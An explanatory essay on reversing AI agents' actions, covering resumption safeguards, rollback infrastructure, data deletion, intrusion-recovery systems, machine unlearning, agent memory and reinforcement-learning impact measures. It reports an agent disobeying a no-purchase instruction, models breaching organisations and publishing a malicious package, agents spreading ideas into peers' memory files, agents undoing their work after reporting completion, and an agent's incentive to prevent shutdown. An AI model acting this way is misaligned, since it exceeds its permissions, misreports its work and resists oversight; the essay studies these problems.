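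ACRFence, a remedy proposed by Zheng and colleagues, would check a restored agent's requests against its list of irreversible actions. If the agent repeated a listed action, the system would return the original reply without performing the action again. If the new request differed in substance, such as by naming another recipient, the system would block it until somebody explicitly chose to start a new line of work. A second language model would decide whether two requests were the same, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that it could be mistaken or deceived. They had not yet built the system. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) extends this work with a formal specification of what resuming an agent should guarantee, measures five frameworks against it, and supplies a repair.

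A company can remove part of the risk without either system by having its payment software, rather than the agent, derive each reference number from the invoice. A second attempt to pay invoice 8841 will then carry the same reference as the first, and the bank can refuse it. Payment by instalments would need a number for each instalment. Before restarting a restored agent, someone should also compare its list of unfinished tasks with the bank statement and the sent folder.

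### Rollbacks that other people have to carry out

The company's own preparations are of limited use when a bank, shop or website has to undo the action. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes "rollback infrastructure", meaning ways to void or reverse an agent's actions and channels through which people could request this. Some of it already exists, since banks void fraudulent payments and social media companies take down posts. Chan and colleagues would make it easier to use, prepare it for many more requests, and build it in areas that have nothing similar.

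They expect it to help users whose agents malfunction or come under someone else's control. It could also protect third parties. If a malicious message takes over one agent and makes it forward the message to others, the messaging service's administrators could withdraw every copy before more agents read it. And it could make people more willing to trade through agents. Two users might agree to reverse a deal if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other. This arrangement comes closest to what the revocability test requires, because the other party has accepted the reversal beforehand. The company then depends on the monitor's verdict rather than the other party's goodwill.

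Chan and colleagues think that rollbacks would be useful immediately, even if few organisations adopted them. That is plausible for changes inside one company, such as the updates to pay and internal data in their example. It is less plausible for a purchase from a stranger, because the shop has to take the order back and the payment service has to return the money. A company gains very little if all its suppliers refuse to take part.

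Shops have a reason to refuse because, as Chan and colleagues point out, they may find it hard to predict demand if customers reverse orders at highly variable rates. A shop that sells 1,000 coats a month could allow for 100 reversals every month by raising its prices slightly. If there are 20 one month and 300 the next, it can't tell how many coats to buy. Examining each request also takes staff or computing time. If the benefits to everyone else outweigh these costs, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could encourage shops to take part, as the United States did with disputed card charges.

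A request may be hard to examine even when everybody is honest. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway. The shop has a record of an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has a record of the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the instruction.

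Luitel proposes giving each task a reference number, which every company involved would record along with a signed statement of what the user allowed. The shop would check the statement before accepting the order, so it would have refused this sale and nobody would have needed a refund. Google's Agent Payments Protocol already produces some of these records, but it does not determine who bears the loss. A user could therefore prove that the agent disobeyed and still have to pay for the shirt.

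Easy rollbacks might also create moral hazard, where people take less care because somebody else will pay for their mistakes. Chan and colleagues worry that developers would put less effort into overseeing their agents and users would watch them less closely, and that the cost would fall on whoever runs the rollback system. They suggest insurance terms, under which rollbacks could be available only to users who pay a premium, a deductible (a fixed first part of each loss), a co-payment (a share of the rest) or some combination of these.

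Suppose an agent wrongly spends €10,000, and the policy has a deductible of €500 and a co-payment of 10 per cent. The company pays

500 + 0.10 × (10,000 − 500) = €1,450

as well as its premium. That is probably enough to make a small company check what its agent is buying. But these terms apply to the user, who may have no means of making the agent more reliable. The developer would feel the cost only if customers left, or if insurers charged more for agents with a poor record. Chan and colleagues leave open whether access to rollbacks should depend on how reliable an agent is.

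They also leave open how people might abuse rollbacks. For example, a customer could order a coat, change his mind and blame his agent. Unless the shop can see what he told the agent to do, it has no good way to tell his request from an honest one. Refusing every such request would protect the shop but hurt customers whose agents really did make a mistake.

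## Data and software that other systems have taken in

The export of account data is easy to undo while the file stays on the company's own storage, because a clerk only has to delete it. Suppose instead that the helper agent uploaded the file to a firm that sells credit information. The file lists all 240 supplier accounts, with the agent's wrong figures. The company now wants the firm to delete the confidential file and correct anything it has worked out from the errors.

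Deleting the file won't be enough to correct the error. By the time the company finds out, the credit firm has shared the file with its partners and used it to calculate an average. A lender has refused a supplier a loan because of it, a software firm has trained a model on it, and another company's purchasing agent has made a note about one of the suppliers.

### Thirty-nine copies

To undo the copying, the company has to find every holder, and every holder has to delete the file from its live storage and backups. People who have read the file will still know what it said.

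Suppose the helper sent the file to three firms, each of them passed it to three more, and each of those did the same. The number of copies outside the company is

3 + 9 + 27 = 39

If each holder has a 95 per cent chance of deleting its copy successfully, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that no copy survives is

0.95³⁹ ≈ 0.135

or a little over 13 per cent. On average, about two copies remain. For a 90 per cent chance of complete deletion, each holder would have to succeed about 99.7 per cent of the time.

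The chance of complete deletion depends heavily on the assumption that the holders succeed or fail independently. Even with each holder's chance of success fixed at 95 per cent, the chance that all 39 succeed could be as high as 95 per cent if they use the same storage provider, because they may then succeed or fail together. It would be zero if at least one holder failed every time, though rarely the same one twice.

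Requests also tend to follow the route that the file took. The company's logs may show the three firms that received the file from the helper, but the company depends on those firms to tell the next nine. If one of the three ignores the request, the 12 holders behind it never hear about it. Suppose that anyone who receives the request has a 95 per cent chance of both deleting the file and passing the request on. The chance of complete deletion is unchanged, since all 39 still have to succeed, but the average number of surviving copies rises to nearly five:

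39 − (3 × 0.95 + 9 × 0.95² + 27 × 0.95³) ≈ 4.9

### The duty to inform other holders

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has rules for passing on such requests, but they cover only personal data, which is information about identifiable people. Personal data includes a self-employed plumber's balance and the name of a supplier's bookkeeper, but not normally a limited company's balance.

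Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances, such as when an organisation has processed it unlawfully. Under Article 19, an organisation that erases or corrects personal data must tell each recipient to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or takes "disproportionate effort". If the person asks, it must also tell them who the recipients are.

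Article 17(2) covers data that the organisation has made public. The organisation can't list everyone who has visited a web page, so it has to take "reasonable steps", given the available technology and the cost, to tell others who are processing the data that the person wants them to erase any links to it and copies of it.

Both provisions are duties to inform. A recipient may have its own legal reason to keep the data, such as a tax rule or a pending lawsuit. In the example, the company would write to the three firms. Any firm that then erased the data under Article 17 would have to inform its own recipients. The notices could reach all 39 holders only if every firm along the way knew where it had sent the file.

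A company can therefore comply with the law and still fail the revocability test, because a reasonable effort may leave copies behind. The right to erasure belongs to the person the data describes, so the company can't use it to make the credit firm delete the accounts of limited companies. It would need a contract or a court order for those.

### Taking the accounts out of an average

The credit firm has combined the 240 accounts with 760 others and published an average balance of €4,050. To take the 240 out again, it needs their total, which is €1,200,000. The corrected average is

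(1,000 × 4,050 − 1,200,000) ÷ 760 = €3,750

If the firm deletes the file before doing this calculation and has no other record of the total, it may have to recalculate the average from the 760 remaining accounts. To correct a median, the firm would need the individual figures from those accounts either way, because a median can't be corrected by subtraction.

The correction also gives something away. Anyone who has both averages and knows how many accounts went into each can work backwards:

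1,000 × 4,050 − 760 × 3,750 = €1,200,000

The firm has now disclosed the total of the accounts it was trying to remove. Reports that quoted the old average are also still in circulation.

### Re-running only what the mistake changed

The lender's program refused the loan because the file showed that the supplier owed the company €1,800. To undo the refusal, the lender has to find the decision, make it again with the right figure and tell the supplier. By then the supplier may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, and it won't get the extra interest back through a new decision.

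The lender may also have made thousands of other decisions since it received the file, most of which have nothing to do with the error. Computer scientists at MIT faced a similar problem in recovering from break-ins, where restoring a backup would erase everyone's later work. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2010), in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*, describe Retro, a system that keeps a detailed history of which programs on a computer read and changed which files. An administrator identifies the unwanted action, and Retro repairs the computer as follows:

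1. Restore the files that the action changed from an earlier copy.
2. Replace the action with one that does nothing.
3. Go forward through the later actions that used those files, and compare what each would read now with what it read originally.
4. Re-run an action if its inputs have changed, and skip it if they haven't.

In the main example, an intruder, Eve, adds an account for herself to the computer's password file. The administrator later adds an account for Alice, who logs in. Removing Eve's line changes a file that Alice's login used. But Retro re-runs only the small function that looked up Alice's entry, gets the same result and leaves the rest of her session alone.

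Retro repaired 58 processes (running programs) in that example, but would have repaired 513 without this comparison of inputs. The lender could save work in the same way. If it refuses loans only to firms with more than €1,000 of overdue debt, correcting a debt from €300 to zero changes no decision, and the repair can stop there.

Kim and colleagues tried Retro on ten attacks, including two they had recorded on a decoy computer. It repaired six without help. For two more, someone had to confirm that a login session belonged to the attacker, and for the last two, a user had to redo some work by hand. One of those last two involved a tampered version of the program that handles remote logins. Every later login had depended on that program, and Retro could not re-run the users' own computers, so it prompted the administrator to repeat each session. Kim and colleagues admit that this would be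 impractical on a real system.

Undoing one action can also unexpectedly affect others. The computer gives each new account the next free number. Without Eve's account, Alice would have received a different number, and Retro would have had to re-run Alice's whole session. Kim and colleagues changed the procedure to try Alice's original number first. An accounting system that numbers its invoices in sequence could have the same problem.

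### Correcting the past in a web application

Retro needs somebody to find the action that caused the problem. Warp, which Chandra, Kim and colleagues (2011) describe in *Intrusion Recovery for Database-backed Web Applications*, can also start from a correction to the software. The administrator supplies the repaired code, and Warp re-runs the past requests that used the faulty version. The fault did not affect requests that give the same result as before. For the rest, Warp restores the affected database rows and looks for later requests that read them.

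Recorded inputs could help a company that knows what mistake its agent made but not which results the mistake affected. For example, if the agent's reconciliation script treated credit notes as invoices, the company could correct the script and re-run it on the recorded inputs to see which balances change.

Warp also records what users type and click in their browsers, so that it can repeat their edits on a repaired page. When an edit no longer makes sense, for instance because the attacker had created the page, Warp prompts the user to decide what to do. In tests on a wiki with 100 users, it repaired all six faults that Chandra and colleagues introduced. Four repairs needed no decisions from users, one needed decisions from three users, and one needed a decision from a single user.

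The speed of a repair depends on how far the mistake has spread. One of the six faults was an administrator mistakenly giving a user rights she shouldn't have had. With 5,000 users, Warp repaired this error in 42 seconds by re-running only 11 of 50,000 page visits. The server had originally spent almost two and a half hours on the 50,000 visits. For two of the attacks with 100 users, Warp had to re-run every visit, and those repairs took nine to ten times as long as the original work. *Automated intrusion recovery for web applications* (2013), a doctoral thesis that covers Warp, therefore claims a time saving only for attacks that affect few requests.

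Changes are harder to attribute on a busy server, where the agent's and the clerks' requests run at the same time. *Ancora* (2025) addresses this by isolating the full sequence of operating-system calls that a single malicious request triggered, then using it to identify which files and database rows to repair.

### Repair requests between services

The credit firm and the lender are separate organisations, and neither would let the other rewind its database. *Recovering from intrusions in distributed systems with DARE* (Kim, Chandra and Zeldovich) extends Retro to groups of computers, but it doesn't help here because it assumes that one organisation runs all the machines. *Asynchronous intrusion recovery for interconnected web services* (Chandra, Kim and Zeldovich, 2013) describes Aire, a system that doesn't make this assumption.

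Each service that runs Aire keeps its own history and attaches an identifier to every request and reply it exchanges with other services. After repairing its own data, it sends a message to any service that received something wrong. The message can replace an earlier request, delete it, add one that should have been sent, or replace an earlier reply. The receiving service checks whether the sender has permission, repairs its own data and sends further messages if necessary.

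So the credit firm could send the lender a replacement for its reply about the supplier. The lender's software would redo the loan decision with the right figure and, if the outcome changed, notify any other service that had relied on the refusal. These messages resemble the notices that Article 19 requires, but they include the correction in a form that software can act on.

In the main test, a mistaken setting in a login service let an attacker register on a question-and-answer site under somebody else's name. The attacker posted code there, and the site copied it to a third service that stores code. The administrator told Aire to delete the request that had changed the setting. The question-and-answer site then re-ran 105 of its 2,196 requests, which took 84 seconds, while the original workload had taken 178. It removed the post and sent the code-storage service a request to remove its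 copy.

A user had already downloaded the code, and the site had already sent out a daily email that included the attacker's question. Aire notified the user and gave the site's administrator a version of the email without the question. These are compensating actions, like those in a saga, but the original email stayed in people's inboxes.

All three systems need to keep records before anything goes wrong, and this slows ordinary work:

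| System | What it repairs | When it re-runs something | Cost in normal use | Records per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retro | One computer | An action's inputs have changed | 35–127% more running time | 4–150 GB |
| Warp | One web application and its users' browser sessions | Corrected code or a changed database result affects a request | 24–27% fewer page visits per second | 2–3.2 GB |
| Aire | Several web services | A request, reply or database entry that it depended on has changed | 19–30% more processor load | 8–12 GB |

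The largest figures come from demanding tests, such as compiling an operating system continuously. On a website for submitting conference papers, Retro added 35 per cent overhead, but almost none when it had a spare processor core. All the figures are for prototypes on hardware of the time.

These records are also copies of the data. Kim and colleagues point out that Retro's logs can contain passwords that the computer would not otherwise have stored. A firm that keeps a complete history so it can repair its mistakes must also search that history when somebody asks it to erase their data.

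### When a service does not cooperate

Aire can repair some services while others are offline. When Chandra, Kim and Zeldovich switched off the code-storage service during the repair, the other two services corrected their own data immediately, which closed the hole the attacker had used. Aire queued the message for the code-storage service, which deleted its copy of the code when it came back online. In another run, the researchers never switched the service back on. Aire eventually stopped trying to deliver the message and notified the administrator of the question-and-answer site, who would have had to contact the service some other way.

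A running service can refuse a repair. In one test, a service rejected a repair message because the sender's permission to act for a user had expired. Aire kept the message until the user logged in again and renewed the permission. Services need to be able to refuse repairs so that they can reject false corrections from attackers. For example, a dishonest supplier might ask the lender to "correct" the supplier's debts to zero.

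Aire can't repair a service that doesn't run Aire, or anything that service passed the data to. The same applies if a service has deleted its old records to save space. Aire then treats that service as permanently unavailable and notifies the administrator of the repair it could not complete.

Getting every organisation to take part would therefore be much harder than adapting the software, which took fewer than 100 lines of new code for the applications in the trial. If the lender doesn't take part, the company has to write letters again. Even if it does, the repair still needs the lender's permission, unless a contract already obliges it to accept repair messages.

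Re-running is harder with AI agents because a language model may not repeat its output exactly, as with the payment that Bob received twice. The argument that Aire's repair messages eventually stop requires each service to behave the same way when it repeats the same work. Aire ensures this by recording anything that varies, such as random numbers, and reusing it. An agent's answer could also be recorded and reused, as long as its inputs are the same. Once the correction changes the inputs, the model has to answer again, and its new answer may differ for reasons unrelated to the correction.

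None of the three systems can undo a disclosure, but Chandra and colleagues suggest a way to find one. The system could give the administrator a list of possible leaks by reporting each request that originally returned confidential data but doesn't in the repaired history.

### Models trained on the file

The software firm has used the file to train a model, adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. No particular weight holds the plumber's balance. Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen data from a model already trained on it.

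Exact unlearning means retraining the model without the file, so that the file has no influence on the new model. The firm needs the rest of its training data and, for a large model, a great deal of money. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues reduce the work by dividing the data into parts, training a separate model on each and combining their answers. With 20 equal parts, removing one record means retraining only one of the 20 models. The firm has to divide the data before training begins, and it should keep the file in one part. If it scatters the 240 accounts at random, all 20 models will almost certainly need retraining.

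Approximate unlearning adjusts a model's existing weights until it behaves as though it had never been trained on the data. This takes far less computation than retraining, but information the model no longer outputs may still be recoverable from it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested such methods in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025). Quantization stores a model's weights less precisely so that it runs on smaller computers. For methods that also try to preserve the model's other abilities, an average of 21 per cent of the knowledge they were meant to remove remained at full precision, and 83 per cent remained after quantization to four bits per weight. The methods had apparently changed the weights so little that rounding cancelled much of the change.

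Exact retraining also has a weakness if anyone still has the old model. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025), by Wu, Pang and colleagues, describes an attack that compares the model's outputs before and after retraining and uses the differences to reconstruct the removed text. In some cases, the comparison doubled the attack's success rate. Comparing the two averages revealed the total of the 240 accounts in much the same way. A firm that has published its model's weights can't recall the old version, so retraining protects the plumber's balance only from people who never downloaded that version.

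Even when every old version of the model is gone, its earlier answers remain, and so do any other models trained on them. The software firm decides whether to retrain. The accounting company can ask it to, but without a contract it can't make the firm pay for retraining.

### Another agent's memory

The purchasing agent has read the file and saved a note that supplier 17 is slow to return overpayments. Whenever someone asks it to compare quotations, it finds the note and ranks that supplier lower. The agent's owner can delete the note in seconds, if anyone knows it exists.

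Ding and colleagues describe several ways such a note can outlast its source. The agent may have merged it into a summary, which survives when the owner deletes the original. Summarising can also remove the identifier or date needed to find it later, so a search for the exported file's name finds nothing. An old summary may also outweigh newer evidence because the agent's search ranks it higher. Checking the agent's current instructions doesn't help, since the mistake is already in its stored memory.

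Undoing the note properly means deleting it, deleting everything the agent derived from it, and reviewing the purchases it influenced. Even then, a supplier who lost an order because of the note won't get that order back.

Restoring the whole memory to an earlier version, as Su and colleagues do with ChronoMem, is simpler, but the agent loses everything useful it has learned since. ChronoMem also keeps a permanent log of everything written to memory, including confidential data, and a rollback only changes which version the agent can read. The agent then behaves as if it had never seen the supplier's balance, but anyone with access to the database can still read the balance in the log.

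Agents can also pass their notes on to each other. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies ideas that lead an agent to spread them to other agents. In one experiment, six agents shared a coding project, and one started with such an idea and instructions to promote it. Some of the others adopted the idea and wrote it into their memory files, which survive when an agent's conversation is erased. The researchers had refined these ideas over many rounds to make them spread, so the results don't show how far an ordinary note about a supplier would spread. They call the risk real but limited at present. Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, and a short warning in an agent's instructions made it almost immune.

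A company cleaning up after its agent therefore has to check the memory files of the agents that received messages from it, and any files they all share, as well as clearing the agent's own conversation.

### A package that ran on 15 systems

Software spreads much as data does, but each copy can also act on the computer that runs it. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, the earliest in April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). One of the models, Mythos 5, had published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers download Python software, and the package had run on 15 systems.

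Withdrawing a package from PyPI stops people from downloading it there, but doesn't remove copies that people have installed or that a company's own download server has saved. It also doesn't undo whatever the package did when it ran. As with the test file on the Australian server, only the owner of each computer had the right to clean it up, so Anthropic could not undo the 15 runs by itself.

Each owner first has to learn that the package ran. Owners can't rely on a public library for this, because it may count downloads without recording who made them. The owner then has to remove the package, replace any passwords or tokens it could have read, and find out what it changed or sent elsewhere. If the owner can't establish what it changed, rebuilding the computer from a clean copy is safer than only deleting the package.

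One of the Retro trials resembles this situation. An administrator installed the wrong browser add-on and noticed the mistake only after using the browser to download some files. Retro removed the add-on and tried to re-run the browser without it, but it could not repeat the browser's exchanges with outside websites, so it prompted the user to redo them. The user skipped this step, knowing that the browser had saved nothing worth keeping. The owners of the 15 systems could attempt this kind of repair only if their computers had been keeping records as detailed as Retro's before the package arrived.

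## Reversibility in impact-measure research

Every repair in the accounting example comes after the agent has acted, and most depend on records kept beforehand. Researchers in reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which an agent learns from a numerical reward which actions to take, have worked on an earlier stage, when the agent chooses its actions. They want the agent to prefer actions whose effects are easy to reverse, so they use impact measures, formulas that score how much its actions change the world. These formulas define reversibility more exactly than the revocability test does, but usually for the agent rather than its principal.

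### Side effects

A reward usually covers little besides the task. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) describe an agent that has to get from one place to another as quickly as possible, with a vase on the shortest path. The reward includes no penalty for breaking the vase, so the agent breaks it. The designer could add one, but would then need a penalty for every other object in the building.

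A ban on all irreversible actions would go too far. An agent that has to make an omelette must break some eggs, and nobody can put an egg back together. Krakovna's group therefore subtracts a penalty that a large enough reward can outweigh. At each step the agent receives

r − λ × d(x; b)

Here r is the reward for the task, x is the state that the agent's action leads to, and b is the baseline state. The deviation d measures the difference between x and b, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If λ is well chosen, the agent goes around the vase, which takes only a little extra time, and still breaks the eggs.

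Choosing λ can be difficult. The usual method is to start with λ so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does its job. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, warn that the useful range may be very narrow. If so, a designer who lowers λ in fixed steps could skip that range and go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does harm.

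### Getting back to the start

The simplest measure of reversibility is whether the agent can return to where it began. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) applied this measure to agents that explore unfamiliar surroundings. They compared such an agent to a skier who avoids a slope into a valley with no lift out. Most exploration methods assumed that an agent could get from any state to any other, but this assumption fails if, for example, a helicopter crashes.

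Under their condition, an agent may follow an exploration plan only if it would probably be able to get home whenever somebody recalled it. Formally, there must be a return plan πᵣ such that

E_β E_{s₀,πₒ} [ E_{S_T,πᵣ} [B] ] ≥ δ

The symbols have the following meanings:

- πₒ is the outbound plan, and s₀ is the home state where it starts.
- T is the time of the recall, and S_T is the state the agent has reached by then.
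- B is 1 if the agent gets back to s₀, and 0 if it doesn't.
- β is the agent's belief about how its surroundings work.
- Each E takes an average. The innermost covers what might happen on the way back, the next what might happen on the way out, and the outermost the different ways the surroundings might work.
- δ is the safety level that the user chooses. At δ = 0.9, the agent must have at least a 90 per cent chance of getting home.

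The agent needs a single return plan that works in every case it considers possible. Suppose it knows that the way home is through either an upper or a lower passage, but not which. A way home certainly exists, but Moldovan and Abbeel count the journey as unsafe because the agent could pick the wrong passage. A company would be in a similar position if it knew that one of its two backups was sound, but not which, and had time to restore only one.

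Planning with an average of the possibilities doesn't work either. Suppose a door on the way home is either permanently open or permanently locked, with equal probability. An agent that keeps pushing has an even chance of never getting through. But if the two possibilities are averaged, each push has a separate 50% chance of success, which wrongly implies that the agent will eventually get through.

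Deciding whether any plan meets the condition is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel replaced the condition with a stricter one that a computer can check efficiently, but it also rejects some safe plans. In one of their small test worlds, the agent had a 0.8 chance of being able to return after a certain move. Under the stricter condition, the 0.2 risk of failure was doubled to 0.4, so the chance of return counted as only 0.6.

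They also simulated a rover on a real two-by-one-kilometre stretch of Martian terrain. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only 5 degrees. Without the condition, it soon got stuck in a crater, having reduced its uncertainty about the terrain by 3,214 units. With the condition, the reduction was 7,680 units at a safety level of 0.98, 12,660 at 0.90 and 35,975 at 0.70. The restriction increased exploration because a stuck rover gathers very little information. A version that used the average terrain did as badly as no restriction.

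*Learning the Arrow of Time* (Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues, 2019) describes how Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues (2017) had an agent learn a second plan for resetting its surroundings after each attempt. The expected success of that reset indicates when the agent has done something irreversible.

### Relative reachability

A measure of return to the start can't distinguish a small loss from a large one. Once the agent has broken one vase, it can't get back to a room full of intact vases, so breaking another 99 adds nothing to its penalty. Krakovna and colleagues addressed this by counting what else the agent can still reach. They define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

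R(x; y) = max_π E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y under a plan π, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. The maximum means that the agent follows the best plan. If γ is 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.9³ = 0.729, and one that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. If γ is 1, distance doesn't matter, and R is the probability of ever getting there. The penalty for not being able to return to the baseline is then 1 − R(x; b).

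Relative reachability compares every state instead of only the baseline:

d_RR(x; b) = (1/|S|) × Σₛ max(R(b; s) − R(x; s), 0)

S is the set of all states, and |S| is the number of states. For each state s, the formula computes how much less reachable s is from the agent's current state than from the baseline, counting any gain in reachability as zero. It then averages the results over all states.

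In a world with five states, A to E, and γ = 1, the agent starts at A, from which it can reach all five. It would stay at A if it did nothing, so A is the baseline. Action 1 leads to B, from which the agent can reach every state except A. Action 2 leads to E, which the agent can never leave.

| State s | R(A; s) | R(B; s) | Loss at B | R(E; s) | Loss at E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
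| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average loss | | | 0.2 | | 0.8 |

The agent can't return to A after either action, so a measure of whether it can return gives both the full penalty of 1. Relative reachability gives action 1 a penalty of 0.2 and action 2 a penalty of 0.8, so an agent that has to choose between them has a reason to prefer action 1.

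The average gives every state equal weight, although losing its tax records would harm a company more than losing the canteen menu. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states differently, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback. An average can also make a serious loss look trivial. In a world with 1,000 states, losing one changes the average by only 0.001, whereas a single irreversible step reduces POLAR's score to zero.

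The exact formula is also impractical outside very small worlds, because it requires computing the reachability between every pair of states. Even if each of the 240 balances in the accounting example could take only two values, there would be 2²⁴⁰ states, more than 10⁷². The group suggests using a representative sample instead.

### Attainable utility

Alex Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli replaced the states with goals. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Turner said his idea had been that an agent could keep its ability to do a range of different things. It might then do well by people even without knowing the goal they really wanted it to pursue. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalises an action for changing how well the agent could achieve a set of other goals. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review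 of the field, write the penalty as

d_AU(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| ÷ Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here s is the current state, a is the action the agent is considering, and ∅ is doing nothing. Qᵢ is the highest score the agent could get on auxiliary goal i if it took a given action now and then pursued only goal i, with later scores discounted. The designer chooses the auxiliary goals, which need not resemble the task.

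Suppose there are three auxiliary goals. If the agent does nothing now, it could later score 10, 6 and 4 on them. If it gives itself an administrator's password, it could score 9, 6 and 7. The penalty is

(|9 − 10| + |6 − 6| + |7 − 4|) ÷ (10 + 6 + 4) = 4 ÷ 20 = 0.2

Three quarters of this penalty comes from a gain, which relative reachability would ignore. Attainable utility counts gains because an agent that becomes much better at many goals has probably acquired power that the task didn't need. If λ is 5 and the password is worth 0.8 to the task, the agent's total is 0.8 − 5 × 0.2 = −0.2, so it does better by leaving the password alone.

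*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the attainable-utility penalty to language-model agents by replacing the scores on auxiliary goals with ratings from a group of overseers.

### Future tasks

In 2020 Krakovna and another group of colleagues proposed judging an agent by how well it could carry out a later task in the same world. Every state is a possible future task, namely to reach that state. The formula, as given by Naiff and Goel and slightly rearranged here, is

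d_FT(x; b) = 1 − (D/|S|) × Σₛ E[γ^max(Nₛ(x), Nₛ(b))]

Nₛ(x) is the smallest number of steps to s from the agent's state, and Nₛ(b) is the smallest number from the baseline. D is 1 if the current task has ended and 1 − γ if it hasn't.

Because of the maximum, the agent's credit is based on whichever route is longer. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a task would have taken three steps from the baseline. The agent's credit is 0.9³ = 0.729 even if it has shortened the task to one step, but falls to 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 if it has lengthened the task to five. The agent gets no credit for keeping a task possible if the task would have been impossible from the baseline, so it has no reason to stop things that would have happened anyway.

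In the five-state world, the penalties are again about 0.2 and 0.8 once the task has ended and γ is very close to 1. Naiff and Goel describe the measure as a variant of relative reachability and say that the two are equivalent when chance plays no part.

### Baselines and offsetting

All these penalties depend on the baseline, and a badly chosen baseline can make the agent behave worse than it would with no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues compare three baselines.

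Using the starting state as the baseline gives the agent a reason to prevent any change. In the Sushi world, a dish travels along a conveyor belt to a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten it, the agent can't return to a state in which the dish exists, so it takes the dish off the belt. In the five-state world, suppose the state would change from A to B even if the agent did nothing. The agent would still receive a penalty of 0.2 for B compared with the starting state, so it would gain by preventing the change. An agent in an accounts office could have the same reason to stop clerks from posting payments.

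The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never done anything. In the five-state example, it is B, which now carries no penalty, while E carries a penalty of 0.6. The agent no longer has a reason to interfere with the customer's dinner, but it may undo its own work.

An impact penalty can give an agent a reason to undo its own work, which is called offsetting. In the Vase world, the agent gets a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls off the end. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline, and the agent keeps incurring a penalty for it after collecting the reward. The agent can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt to break. An accounting agent with the same incentive might correct the 240 balances, report that it had finished and then restore the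 errors.

The stepwise inaction baseline is instead the state the world would be in if the agent had done everything it did up to the previous step, then nothing on its last step. The agent receives a penalty for each change once, when it makes the change, and reversing the change later doesn't cancel that penalty.

On its own, this misses delayed effects. Suppose the accounting agent installs the nightly script in the afternoon. The ledger doesn't change immediately, so a measure based only on the ledger gives no penalty. By midnight the script is part of the baseline, so the agent isn't penalized for its effects then either. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add inaction rollouts. They simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing after installing the script, and what would happen if it did nothing and had never installed the script, then compare the two.

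### The gridworld experiments

The group tested every combination of baseline and measure in small grid worlds, training each agent for 10,000 rounds and averaging over 20 repetitions. In a third world, Box, the agent has to push a box out of its way and can do so by a short route that traps the box in a corner or a longer one that doesn't. The results for relative reachability were:

| World | Unwanted behaviour | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
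|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Takes the dish off the belt | Yes | No | No |
| Vase | Puts the vase back to break | No | Yes, in three of four versions | No |
| Box | Traps the box in a corner | No | No | No |

The version that avoided offsetting in the Vase world penalized only permanent losses. Lifting the vase off the belt was reversible, so there was no penalty for the agent to offset.

Measures of the agent's ability to return to the baseline failed in the Box world under all three baselines. Whichever way the agent pushed the box, the agent ended up on the other side of it and couldn't restore the original arrangement exactly, so both routes received the same penalty. In the Sushi world, such a measure avoided interference when the starting state was the baseline, but only because the penalty was always at its maximum and so had no influence.

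An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 out of 1 in the Sushi world and 0.98 in the Vase world, so those experiments mostly show the harm a badly designed penalty can do. The Box world is better evidence that a well-designed one helps, since the agent without a penalty scored 0 there. The researchers also had advantages that a company would lack. They used a perfect simulator to work out what would happen if the agent did nothing, and they chose the λ that gave the best result on a score the agent couldn't see.

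### When undoing or doing nothing is the right choice

It is sometimes better for an agent to undo its own actions. Lindner and colleagues use an example from the future-tasks paper, in which an agent opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise baseline with rollouts penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door and does not remove the penalty if it then closes the door, so the agent has no reason to close it. In the accounting example, cancelling the helper's token at the end of the job would be a similarly useful cleanup step.

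"Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks" proposed keeping the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent for as long as the task remains complete, so that it wouldn't undo its own result. Lindner and colleagues object that many tasks have no clear moment of completion, and that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting might also outweigh the harm a finished task causes. An agent that is still rewarded after finishing also has a reason to prevent its shutdown.

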